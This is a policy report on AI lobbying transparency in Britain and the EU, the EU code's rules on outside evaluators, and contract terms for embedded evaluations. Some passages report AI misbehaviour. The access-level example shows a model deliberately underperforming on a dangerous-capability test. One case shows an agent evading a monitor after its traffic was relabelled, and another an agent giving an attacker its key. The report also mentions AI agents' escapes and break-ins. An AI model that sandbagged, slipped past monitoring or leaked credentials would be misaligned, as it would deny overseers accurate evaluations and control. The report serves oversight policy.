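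A 2014 law requires consultant lobbyists to register before they contact a minister or permanent secretary on behalf of a paying client. They must name their clients within two weeks of the end of each quarter. The register is therefore much more up to date than the ministers' lists, but its entries do not name the minister or give the date or subject of the contact.

A lobbying firm that a developer pays to write to a minister has to name the developer in Britain's lobbying register, but nobody has to register anything if the developer's own policy director sends the same letter. Transparency International UK estimates that at most 4% of the organisations in departments' meeting lists also appear in the register. A developer's absence from the register is therefore almost no evidence about whether the company lobbies. The American register has faults, but it does include companies that employ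 their own lobbyists.

### Two accounts of a meeting with OpenAI

On February 10, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, met Sam Altman, Chris Lehane and Sandro Gianella of OpenAI. His department, DSIT, gave the purpose as discussing the AI "ecosystem" and UK AI policy, which a reader could have guessed from the company's name. The entry names all three visitors, which is more than the rules require, but it does not show which policy they discussed, what OpenAI wanted, who asked for the meeting or who else attended.

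Papers released under freedom-of-information law provide some of these answers. According to Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025), Kyle and Gianella discussed the importance of digital government, and the meeting also covered the government's digital wallet and GOV.UK app. Matt Clifford, the government's AI adviser, also attended. The papers describe a conversation about public services, which the description "UK AI policy" does not make clear. OpenAI could hope to sell its products in that field, and it signed a memorandum with the government covering public services that July.

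Kyle met two of OpenAI's competitors on the same day.

| Company | Purpose in DSIT's list | What Tech.eu found in the released papers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The AI ecosystem and UK AI policy | Digital government, the digital wallet and the GOV.UK app; Clifford attended |
| Google DeepMind | The UK's AI ecosystem, and AI policy | Digital inclusion; Kyle asked for a further discussion of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match humans at any task; Clifford attended |
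| Anthropic | The coming memorandum of understanding and the UK's AI ecosystem | The Paris AI summit and the direction of future summits |

The official list describes the OpenAI and Google DeepMind meetings in nearly identical terms, although the conversations were quite different. DSIT entered Google DeepMind as "GDM", so a search for "DeepMind" would miss this meeting. The Anthropic entry is more useful because it mentions the memorandum, which Tech.eu does not list among that meeting's topics. Tech.eu's account is fuller, but it summarises papers that officials had redacted, so it has gaps that the official list can sometimes fill.

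Tech.eu published its article on May 13, more than six weeks before the date on DSIT's list. Requests are often slower. In August 2024 a junior minister, Feryal Clark, held a roundtable on the government's plans for AI regulation. DSIT lists 19 organisations as attending, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, two regulators and several think tanks. On April 8, 2025, someone requested the papers on this and four other meetings. DSIT answered on June 5, after 38 working days instead of the usual 20, and disclosed only part of what it held.

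The requester had found the five meetings in the published lists and quoted their dates. Even when the descriptions are poor, people can use these lists to work out which papers to ask for. They can't do this for a special adviser's meeting unless someone tells them about it first.

### Who met ministers about data centres

Spotlight on Corruption used both kinds of record to study AI growth zones, areas where the government helps companies build data centres, for instance with faster access to electricity. The group's *Zoned Out*, published on October 27, 2026, covers meetings between July 2024 and June 2026. The group sent 40 freedom-of-information requests to 18 public bodies, according to *UK government held 137 meetings with businesses on data centres*, UA.News' summary of a Guardian article.

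That headline misstates the main figure. The text below it gives 137 as the number of companies and adds that officials met some of them more than once. *Zoned by the Applicants*, by the blogger europeanpowell, confirms that ministers met 137 different businesses, which made 242 appearances in total. The number of meetings differs from both figures, because several companies can attend one roundtable. The blogger advised on the investigation and opposes the zones, but has no obvious reason to get this detail wrong.

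Businesses and their trade associations accounted for 84% of ministers' meetings with outside groups on data centres. Ministers met one trade union and two community groups, and they met each community group only after deciding to put a growth zone in that group's area. One of the two, from Chapelhall in Scotland, met the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, on the day the government announced the Lanarkshire zone. Permanent secretaries and directors general held 95% of their meetings on data centres with businesses and the rest with regulators, according to europeanpowell.

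No environmental organisation met a minister or either rank of senior official on the subject, although data centres can use large amounts of water and electricity. The government set up a working group on sustainability, but Spotlight on Corruption found that it had no environmental groups as members and had met only once by July 2026.

A government spokesperson replied that data centres must create jobs in Britain, benefit communities, use clean energy and consume water responsibly. The spokesperson added that the government seeks to work with industry, local authorities, environmental groups and communities, UA.News reports. The reply does not contradict the investigation's figures. Junior officials may well have met environmental groups, but the published lists would not show those meetings. The government could support its answer by publishing records of them. It would still have to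 explain why ministers met companies but not environmental groups.

The investigation also counted 38 ministers, senior civil servants and special advisers who took jobs with companies in the AI sector between July 2024 and September 2026. Nine came from DSIT, including Imran Shafi, the department's director of AI opportunities, who joined the data-centre company Nscale in June 2025. europeanpowell also reports that Anthropic hired Matt Clifford, who wrote the plan that proposed the growth zones, to lobby the government in August 2026. Eighteen months earlier, Clifford had sat in on Kyle's meetings with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of Anthropic's main competitors. The rules on jobs after government service do not cover unpaid advisers like Clifford.

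These moves show that companies value former officials' knowledge and contacts, but they are not evidence that anyone favoured a future employer while in government. To judge that, an outsider would need to know when the job talks began and what the official decided afterwards.

### From access to influence

The lists are good evidence that environmental groups had no formal meetings with ministers about data centres, because a department that followed the rules would have listed such a meeting unless an exemption applied. The lists don't record requests that ministers turned down, so they can't show whether environmental groups were refused meetings or never asked for them.

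The 84% share of meetings held with businesses may reflect how British ministers generally work more than anything specific to AI. Ministers who want data centres have to talk to the companies that build them, and businesses dominate ministers' meetings on other subjects too. Spotlight on Corruption's earlier study found that Treasury ministers met HSBC and Barclays more often than they met charities, consumer bodies and other public interest groups of every kind.

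Growth in the number of meetings is also hard to interpret. Transparency International UK counted 42 AI-related contacts with British ministers, Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament in 2022, and almost 500 in 2025. Some of the increase must come from hospitals, banks and publishers that now mention AI when they discuss their usual business. The group could also classify what lobbyists wanted in the Scottish contacts, where 63% argued for more use of AI or more infrastructure for it and 9% discussed its risks. The one-line descriptions of Westminster meetings seldom show what position a visitor took.

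The timing of a meeting does not establish that it influenced a decision. Anthropic signed its memorandum with the government on February 13, 2025, three days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Kyle. But the two sides had already planned the memorandum, since DSIT's list calls it "upcoming" in the stated purpose of the meeting. Ministers can also use meetings to inform companies. At one of his meetings with Anthropic that quarter, Kyle explained the government's decision to rename the AI Safety Institute.

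Timing is similarly weak evidence of exclusion. europeanpowell objects that research institutes and a trade union body met ministers only on January 9, 2025, two working days before the government published its AI plan. But DSIT's list shows that Kyle met Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and three other companies about the plan's objectives on January 6, 7 and 8. If those had been the companies' first conversations about the plan, they would have had hardly more chance than the institutes and the union body to change the text. The objection is stronger for companies that had met ministers earlier, such as Nscale, which did so on December 3.

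The investigation's best evidence that companies shaped government action is a jobs estimate in a press release. In September 2025 the government promised 5,000 jobs from a growth zone in north-east England. After a freedom-of-information request from the campaign group Foxglove, DSIT acknowledged that the estimate came from the data centres' developer. It had also reused the figure for South Wales, and it later scaled it down to promise 3,400 jobs in Lanarkshire. The government had adopted a company's claim as its own case for the policy, which a count of meetings could not have revealed. The evidence does not show that ministers would have rejected the zones if they had seen a lower estimate.

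## The European Union's code for general-purpose AI: a duty to use outside evaluators, and the lobbying over its text

American and British developers admit outside testers voluntarily. In the European Union, a developer that signs the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promises to have independent evaluators test most of its powerful new models before release. Several signatories had taken part in the talks over the code's wording, and campaigners complained that the companies had better access to the drafters than anyone else.

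### A voluntary code under a binding law

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models and reduce the risks, but it does not mention outside evaluators. External testing appears only in a recital, an explanatory passage without binding force, which refers to "internal or independent external testing" "as appropriate".

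The code, which fills in the act's details, is a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts and published on July 10, 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company that signs the code can show that it complies with the act by following it, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other methods. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), by the chairs who drafted the safety chapter, adds that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

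By April 2026 the Commission listed 28 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the rules on evaluators. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the list. Meta had not signed by late July, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Meta must still comply with Article 55, but it could argue that tests by its own staff are enough. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in November that the act itself obliges providers of very capable models to use outside experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The wording of Article 55 gives this reading limited support.

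### When a company needs outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the code requires independent external evaluations in addition to the company's own. The external evaluations are part of the full risk assessment a company must complete before putting a model on the market. The assessment always covers four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.

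A company need not use outside evaluators for a given risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. The new model must create no materially different route to harm, score at most negligibly higher on quick benchmarks, and have no known feature that would materially raise the risk. A developer's new flagship will seldom qualify, because it usually scores higher, but a cheaper version might. The older model must have passed the full assessment or been on the market before the code appeared. A model from early 2025 can therefore be used for comparison even if no outsider tested it, as long as the company has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

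The other exception applies when a company searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough. Appendix 3.5 does not stop a company from demanding the right to approve what evaluators publish, so a search could fail because qualified evaluators refuse that condition. The company would have to justify the missing evaluation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and the office might not accept its justification.

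To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience with model tests and good information security. If they need commercially confidential information, they must agree to protect it, so some form of NDA will be normal. To count as independent, they must not depend on the company financially, operationally or for management, and the company must not control their conclusions. This definition doesn't require that evaluators be free to publish those conclusions. OpenAI's veto over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol would probably be compatible with it, because OpenAI could have blocked the report without changing METR's opinion.

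The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues, in their January 2026 paper on dangerous-capability evaluations, treat this as a requirement, but because it is only an example, a company could argue for less. METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks, about 15 business days. OpenAI released that model five days after the act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The Commission could not fine anyone for breaching those duties until a year after they began to apply.

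Evaluators get stronger publication rights once a model is on the market. A signatory must then give an adequate number of them free access to its most capable released version, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to the models' reasoning where it exists, and must publish its criteria for choosing them. It may not retaliate against evaluators for their findings if they follow certain rules, such as not misusing users' data. It cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, except in unusual cases such as a finding that would itself make an attack easier. Appendix 3.5 sets no such deadline for evaluations before release, so an evaluator who finds a flaw then may have to keep quiet about it for longer than one who finds it after release.

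The duty to use outside evaluators mostly does not cover models that a company uses only internally. The code calls for lighter tests throughout a model's life, but these need not involve outsiders. Appendix 3.5 would not have required anyone outside OpenAI to examine the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### What reaches the AI Office and the public

A signatory describes its tests in a Model Report, which the AI Office receives without redactions unless national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary.

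| Information | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Test results that bear on systemic risk | All of them, with the methods and at least five random samples from each test | A high-level description |
| Outside evaluators' own reports | Any that are available, as far as confidentiality obligations allow | Nothing required |
| Access and resources the evaluators had | A description from the company or directly from the evaluators | Nothing required |
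| Reasons for using no outside evaluator | A justification | Nothing required |
| Effect of outside findings on the release decision | A description | Nothing required |

A company must publish the summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove commercially sensitive information and anything whose disclosure would weaken its safeguards. No clause requires a redaction statement, so if a summary doesn't mention outside evaluators, readers cannot tell whether there were none or the company left them out.

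Confidentiality can also limit what the regulator sees. If an NDA covers an evaluator's report, the company may have grounds to withhold it from the AI Office, though it must still hand over the relevant results. This matters when the evaluator's doubts are more important than its scores, as in METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's employee survey. Evaluators can write to the AI Office directly about their access and resources, for example to report that they had five days instead of twenty.

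The AI Office may learn of all this after launch. A company acting in good faith can send the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if it first provides an interim version. The interim version must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and state whether outside evaluators' input informed the decision, but it does not have to include their reports.

### Enforcement by December 2026

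The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Office can also demand documents, test a model itself, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict sales.

The Commission sent its first requests for information in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one group of requests covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. Mondaq dates the requests to August 29, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives August 24. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents providers before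 the regulator and August 29 was a Saturday, on the same weekend that Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn. The Commission said that more than 30 companies had received requests but did not name them, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

Virkkunen said in November that the companies had answered and that the AI Office was analysing the replies. On November 6 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their models' break-ins. Under the code, a signatory must send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. Virkkunen confirmed that the companies had reported incidents, but said the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

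Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The public therefore cannot yet tell whether the AI Office considers any developer's use of outside evaluators adequate.

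The regulator may also have trouble checking what companies report. A full Model Report is a large improvement on a press release, but the company still writes it. Three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

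### What an evaluator could find at each access level

The code calls for "adequate" access and lists some deeper kinds of access that a company should give "as appropriate", without specifying when. Charnock and colleagues try to make these terms concrete by defining three access levels. At Access Level 1, an evaluator can question the model and read its answers and reasoning, switch off the filters around it, and use a version trained without refusals. At Access Level 2, the evaluator can also see the probabilities behind the model's choice of words and retrain the model on the evaluator's own data. At Access Level 3, the evaluator can also inspect and change the numbers inside the model as it runs, and read the company's full internal test reports.

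In this example, a test measures whether a model could help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. It has 500 multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems, each with four options. The released model gets 30% right, barely better than guessing. The scores are invented, but the kinds of access come from the paper.

| Level | What the evaluator does | Result | What the evaluator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
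| None before release | Tests the product on sale | 30% | The model does not know the answers, or will not give them |
| 1 | Uses the version without refusals and reads its reasoning | 45% | Refusals hid some of the knowledge |
| 2 | Retrains the model briefly on harmless laboratory questions | 65% | The model knew more than it showed, and someone able to retrain it could get at that knowledge |
| 3 | Inspects the model's internal activity and the company's own tests | 65%, with signs that the model recognised right answers and gave wrong ones | The model may have underperformed deliberately |

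The probabilities available at Level 2 also greatly reduce the number of queries an evaluator needs. Suppose the model answers a question with a single letter and picks the right one 30% of the time. An evaluator at Level 1 who asks 100 times gets an estimate with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. An evaluator at Level 2 can read the 30% from one reply, so the whole test takes 500 queries instead of 50,000. The reduction is smaller when a model reasons at length before answering, because the probabilities then vary with the reasoning in each reply.

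An evaluator restricted to Level 1 might honestly report that the model gave a beginner limited help, and readers could not tell that 20 percentage points were missing. A published result is therefore much easier to interpret if it states the level of access. Charnock and colleagues think Level 2 is practical now because existing safeguards, such as remote interfaces that keep the model on the company's servers, can sufficiently limit the security risks of deeper access.

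Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to three standards in the code's definition of "appropriate": best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. They read Level 1 as the minimum for a signatory, which may be too lenient. Under the code's opening principles, appropriate measures will often have to meet at least the state of the art, unless simpler methods can conclusively rule out the risk. That would make Level 2 the normal standard for a powerful new model. The standard also rises as companies' practice changes. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator with Level 3 access to a closed model. By November, OpenAI had agreed to let Goodfire study its models' internal workings during training.

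### OpenAI's 2022 paper

Developers began trying to shape these rules years before the code existed. The Commission's original 2021 proposal placed strict duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software for screening job applicants. Lawmakers then considered whether general-purpose systems should count as high-risk too.

In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper on the draft law. Time obtained it from the Commission under the EU's freedom-of-information rules, and the public first learned of its contents from Billy Perrigo's article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote of its leading model, though it accepted that people could use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have treated systems as high-risk if they produced text or images that people might mistake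 for human work, arguing that a separate duty to label such content would be enough.

The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment's wording. OpenAI may have influenced this change, but Google and Microsoft had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that put AI to risky uses, and lawmakers may have decided on their own that the amendment was too broad. OpenAI got what it wanted on this clause, but the law ended up regulating it more heavily. ChatGPT appeared two months after OpenAI sent its paper, and the final act included a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which contains the duties in Article 55.

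OpenAI told Time that it had sent the paper at the request of policymakers. Time published its article on June 20, six days after the Parliament's vote. If the Commission had released the paper when it arrived, critics could have responded while the text could still be changed.

### Who was in the room for the code

The act gives providers a privileged role in drafting codes. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite them to "participate", while civil society groups, academics and others may "support the process". Nearly 1,000 people and organisations joined the general sessions on this code. When the chairs published their third draft in March 2025, the European Commission announced dedicated workshops for model providers and for representatives of member states. It said the chairs also planned to invite civil society groups and companies that build on the models to further workshops.

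Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence, and its German counterpart LobbyControl objected in *Coded for privileged access* (2025) that providers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants relied on written comments and an online tool for voting on which questions the chairs should answer. The same two groups put the technology industry's spending on EU lobbying at €151 million in 2025, up 55% since 2021, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026). That total covers lobbying on every subject. The workshops are better evidence about the code because they show who could answer the drafters' questions and doubts in person.

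The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, and the final version has ten.

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the text | A separate commitment on independent external assessors | An appendix on model evaluations, plus a measure on monitoring after release |
| Work of the outsiders before release | Assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations | Model evaluations |
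| Main exception | The model is sufficiently safe | The model is similarly safe or safer than an older one, or a search for evaluators fails |

The second row is the most important because an outsider who assesses systemic risk can question the company's safeguards and its reasons for releasing the model. A model evaluator can stop at test scores, although the code extends model evaluations to the effectiveness of safeguards.

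CCIA Europe, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, had complained that the third draft still contained burdensome external risk assessments. The later, narrower wording was closer to what CCIA wanted. But the chairs were shortening the whole chapter at the time, other participants may have made the same point, and the duty CCIA disliked remained.

Companies also have a good case for being consulted. Only they know how long a model stays unchanged before release, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much in 20 business days that evaluators test something different from the product. Developers can also point out that some forms of access would reveal a model's architecture. Without this information, drafters might write a rule that companies could comply with formally but not in practice. But companies don't need private workshops to make these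 points. A developer can explain most practical problems in a document that evaluators can read and dispute, and put the few real secrets in a confidential annex.

### The register and the minutes

The EU's Transparency Register covers companies' own lobbyists as well as lobbying firms, trade groups, charities and think tanks. An entry lists the laws an organisation tracks, the number of people who work on them, and its yearly spending, given as a range. There is no fine for staying out, but commissioners and senior officials may not meet unregistered lobbyists, so a developer that wants such meetings has to register.

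Since late 2014, the Commission has also required commissioners, their political staff and directors-general, who head its departments, to publish each meeting with lobbyists within two weeks. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen met Sam Altman in Brussels on June 1, 2023, while the Parliament was preparing its vote on the AI Act. The rules required an entry for such a meeting, giving the date, place, organisation and subject. The entry would appear far sooner than the British lists and be more specific than the American reports, but it would not show what Altman asked for.

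Since the start of 2025, the rules have covered all Commission managers, about 1,500 people instead of 400, and have required minutes of meetings. The managers who run the AI Office now have to list their meetings with developers. The change came too late to cover OpenAI's lobbying in 2022, but it covered the last six months of work on the code.

The EU's disclosure rules do not cover all lobbying over the code. The code's chairs were outside experts, so a developer's conversation with one of them did not need an entry unless a Commission manager also took part. National governments, which can change EU laws, follow their own disclosure rules. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The French developer Mistral wanted lighter rules, and one of its advisers, Cédric O, had been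 France's digital minister until 2022. The EU register would not show any contacts he had with officials in Paris.

The Commission can also leave out a meeting if disclosing it would harm an investigation or reveal sensitive business information. If it opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, it could use this exception for meetings about their safety tests, including any in which they ask for a lenient reading of Appendix 3.5.

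## Contract clauses and audit laws for external evaluation

The EU code requires outside evaluators for most powerful new models but leaves evaluators' right to publish before release largely to the contract. American evaluators depend on contracts for nearly everything. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they work without uniform rules and have much less power than the companies they assess. In autumn 2026, evaluators and researchers wrote down what a fair contract should contain, while several American states were adopting or preparing laws on outside assessment.

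### Three proposals

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published an open letter setting out minimum conditions for embedding evaluators. On October 14, METR published its principles for working with AI companies. The next day, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would get employee-like access. The longest proposal is the September paper on embedded assessments by Charnock and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI policy research organisation GovAI. The paper covers seven questions: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, on what terms, what they publish, and whom they tell about serious problems.

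The proposals are closest on independence. Charnock and colleagues take their minimum requirements from the forum's letter. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, have no significant commercial ties to the developer, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. These conditions appear to allow a flat fee. METR is stricter, since it takes no money from AI companies and bars donations from employees of frontier developers.

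Comparing Charnock and colleagues' recommendations with the terms METR has worked under helps with the other points. METR accepted some of those terms before it wrote its principles.

| | Charnock and colleagues recommend | METR's terms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers | Close to that at Anthropic; one training run at OpenAI |
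| Payment | None tied to findings | No company money, but free use of models |
| Editorial control | Always with the evaluator | With METR for the four-company report; OpenAI could block the report on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, with a statement of whether the cuts matter | Narrow categories for the embedded team at Anthropic; any non-public information in several other projects |
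| Escalation | A named senior employee, then the board | No formal route described for the March pilot at Anthropic |
| Frequency | Continuous presence, with detailed reports at least quarterly | Two four-company assessments in the year, plus separate projects |

Evaluators have accepted weaker terms than they ask for. The forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, which agreed in November not to publish its results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, a restriction that is hard to reconcile with full editorial control. A small nonprofit may reasonably decide that limited access is better than none, but a minimum condition does little if a company can find an evaluator willing to waive it. The conditions would work better if evaluators jointly refused weaker terms, though the public might then get fewer evaluations for a while.

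OpenAI's stated position sounds similar. In September, according to Reuters, it called for both sides to agree on what assessors may examine and see before testing begins, and to be open about their methods and any conflicts of interest. Assessors would control their findings, and developers could protect sensitive information. Yet a contract that Reuters saw can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If "confidential" covers everything the evaluator learns on site, the clause gives the company control over most of the report.

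### Scope, further access and interviews

A scope clause lists the questions the evaluator may investigate. Publishing the clause and its exclusions shows what the developer kept off limits. It also makes readers less likely to mistake a narrow study for an assessment of the whole company, and makes it harder for the developer to narrow the study once it starts to go badly. Charnock and colleagues want every embedded assessment to cover at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and the alignment of the models.

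The clause should also specify when assessments happen. A company that decides case by case can invite evaluators when it expects good results. A contract could instead list events that trigger a review, such as a large jump in a model's abilities, a change to agents' permissions or a serious incident. The developer then loses control over the timing and may have to spare engineers for the review during a crisis. It still has to tell the evaluator that the event happened, because many triggers are visible only inside the company.

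Evaluators will need things nobody listed in the scope, however carefully the two sides write it. During the March pilot at Anthropic, METR found that the company monitored only traffic that its software labelled as coming from Claude Code, its coding tool. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic, which then bypassed the monitor. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so an evaluator could hardly have asked for the relevant code in advance.

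Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer grant requests for more information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should give to the evaluator. This prevents evaluators from being limited to the evidence the company first selects. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set of transcripts only after the investigators had drafted a warning about the gaps. The drawbacks are an unpredictable security burden and arguments over whether each request is necessary. Evaluators could also publish the number of requests and refusals, which would reveal almost nothing secret.

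Interviews raise a different problem, because employees can withhold help without formally refusing anything. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. They worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed the researchers' account of why it had dismissed them. Evaluators lose information if employees believe that account, whether or not it is correct.

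A useful interview clause would let evaluators choose whom to question and speak to them privately. It would also protect employees who answer in good faith and forbid the company from asking who said what. The developer would lose some control over its secrets, since people reveal more in conversation than in documents, including complaints they have not raised with management. The contract can address that risk by controlling what evaluators take away and publish, as the attestation rule in OpenAI's agreement with Apollo does. If the company also chooses the interviewees, evaluators will miss some of what employees would have told them.

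### Leaks and METR's security record

Developers have good reason to worry about evaluators' security. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from that spring. In March, a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page. The researcher had built the app largely with AI-written code, and a fault in it silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the server, and one of the agents gave the attacker its access key when asked. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of a developer's models.

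METR's internal barriers limited the damage, because the key gave access only to public models and the researcher had no access to sensitive information. The barriers worked less well in May, when METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases while attackers were probing its public systems. The database was supposed to hold only results from non-sensitive models, but someone had included some sensitive model data by mistake. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR saw no sign that the attackers had discovered it, and believes nobody took sensitive information in either incident.

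METR sorts companies' data into four categories by sensitivity. The least sensitive is already public, and the next comes from public models. The third includes outputs from private models, hidden reasoning, and credentials for models without their usual safeguards. The fourth covers trade secrets such as training methods, along with release dates and internal incidents. Under METR's general confidentiality policy, which has six levels, staff label chat channels and documents by sensitivity. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as the name of a calendar event on a meeting-room display or a bet on a prediction market. Saying that METR lacks access to something can also reveal what it has access to.

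In the May incident, one misplaced dataset put third-category material where an outsider could in principle reach it, which shows the limits of such rules. The incident supports Charnock and colleagues' argument for on-site work, where the evaluator uses the developer's computers and the data stays in the building. A security clause can require company devices, activity logs, limits on copying and prompt notice of any breach. The developer pays for equipment, supervision and vetting.

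Security terms can also give the developer too much power. If the company holds the only copy of the evaluator's notes, the evaluator could find it hard to dispute a redaction later. Charnock and colleagues mention escrow, in which a third party holds the notes, as one answer. Neither of METR's incidents involved a published report, and a right to approve publication would not have protected the stolen key or the exposed database. The risk of theft is therefore a reason to control how evaluators store information, but not what they conclude.

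### Payment and conflicts of interest

In an interview with CNBC, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked of evaluators, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" An evaluator paid by the company it assesses may soften a finding to win the next contract. A conflict-of-interest clause is meant to prevent this by limiting payments and other business between the two, and by requiring the evaluator to disclose any that remain.

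Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work, which Accenture's AI business Faculty leads. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The forum argues in its letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture would not meet that condition, however honest its staff are, because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

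A practical argument in Anthropic's favor is that a large consultancy can supply more people than a nonprofit, and excluding every firm that does business with a developer would leave few big ones. But a firm that has a valuable partnership with the developer risks losing more than its audit fee if it writes a damaging report. Financial auditing had the same problem. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the energy company Enron than from auditing its accounts, which turned out to be fraudulent.

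Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, starting with members of their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. No single company could then cut off an evaluator's income. The money would still come from the industry, so the fund would need managers the companies could not easily replace.

METR avoids fees but receives free model credits, and the March theft gives an idea of their value. The stolen model use, worth $600,000, came from these credits, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on the key. An evaluator that had to buy such credits would need a much larger budget. A conflict clause should at least require evaluators to disclose this kind of support, as METR does. A contract could also guarantee the credits until the final report appears.

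The prospect of a future job can influence evaluators as much as present fees. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator joins the developer or one of its competitors, and occasional rotation of staff. The waiting period is mostly good for the developer, since it also protects trade secrets. But it makes recruiting harder for the evaluation organization, because few people have the necessary skills and many of them may want to work for an AI company later.

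### Publication deadlines and permitted redactions

A company that cannot veto a report can still delay it until it no longer matters. For example, the public summary of the monitoring review at OpenAI came out after OpenAI had changed the system. A deadline clause gives the company a fixed time to comment, after which the evaluator may publish. The company's lawyers and engineers must then read the draft quickly, and the contract needs an exception for flaws that attackers could still exploit. That exception needs its own limit, because a company could otherwise delay publication by leaving an embarrassing flaw unrepaired.

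*Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that evaluators like METR have to justify in advance any information they want to make public. A closed list of redactable material shifts that burden to the company, which has to show that a passage falls into one of the listed categories. The evaluator may publish everything else. If the company's lawyers forget a category, the company can't redact material in it, so it will prefer a general word such as "confidential".

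The categories of permitted redactions also have to be narrow. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed allowing developers to redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" is a weak limit, since nearly any serious fault in a product could hurt sales. The closed list that Anthropic later agreed with METR is better because it specifies kinds of information, including customer data and details of model architecture, instead of the harm that publication might do.

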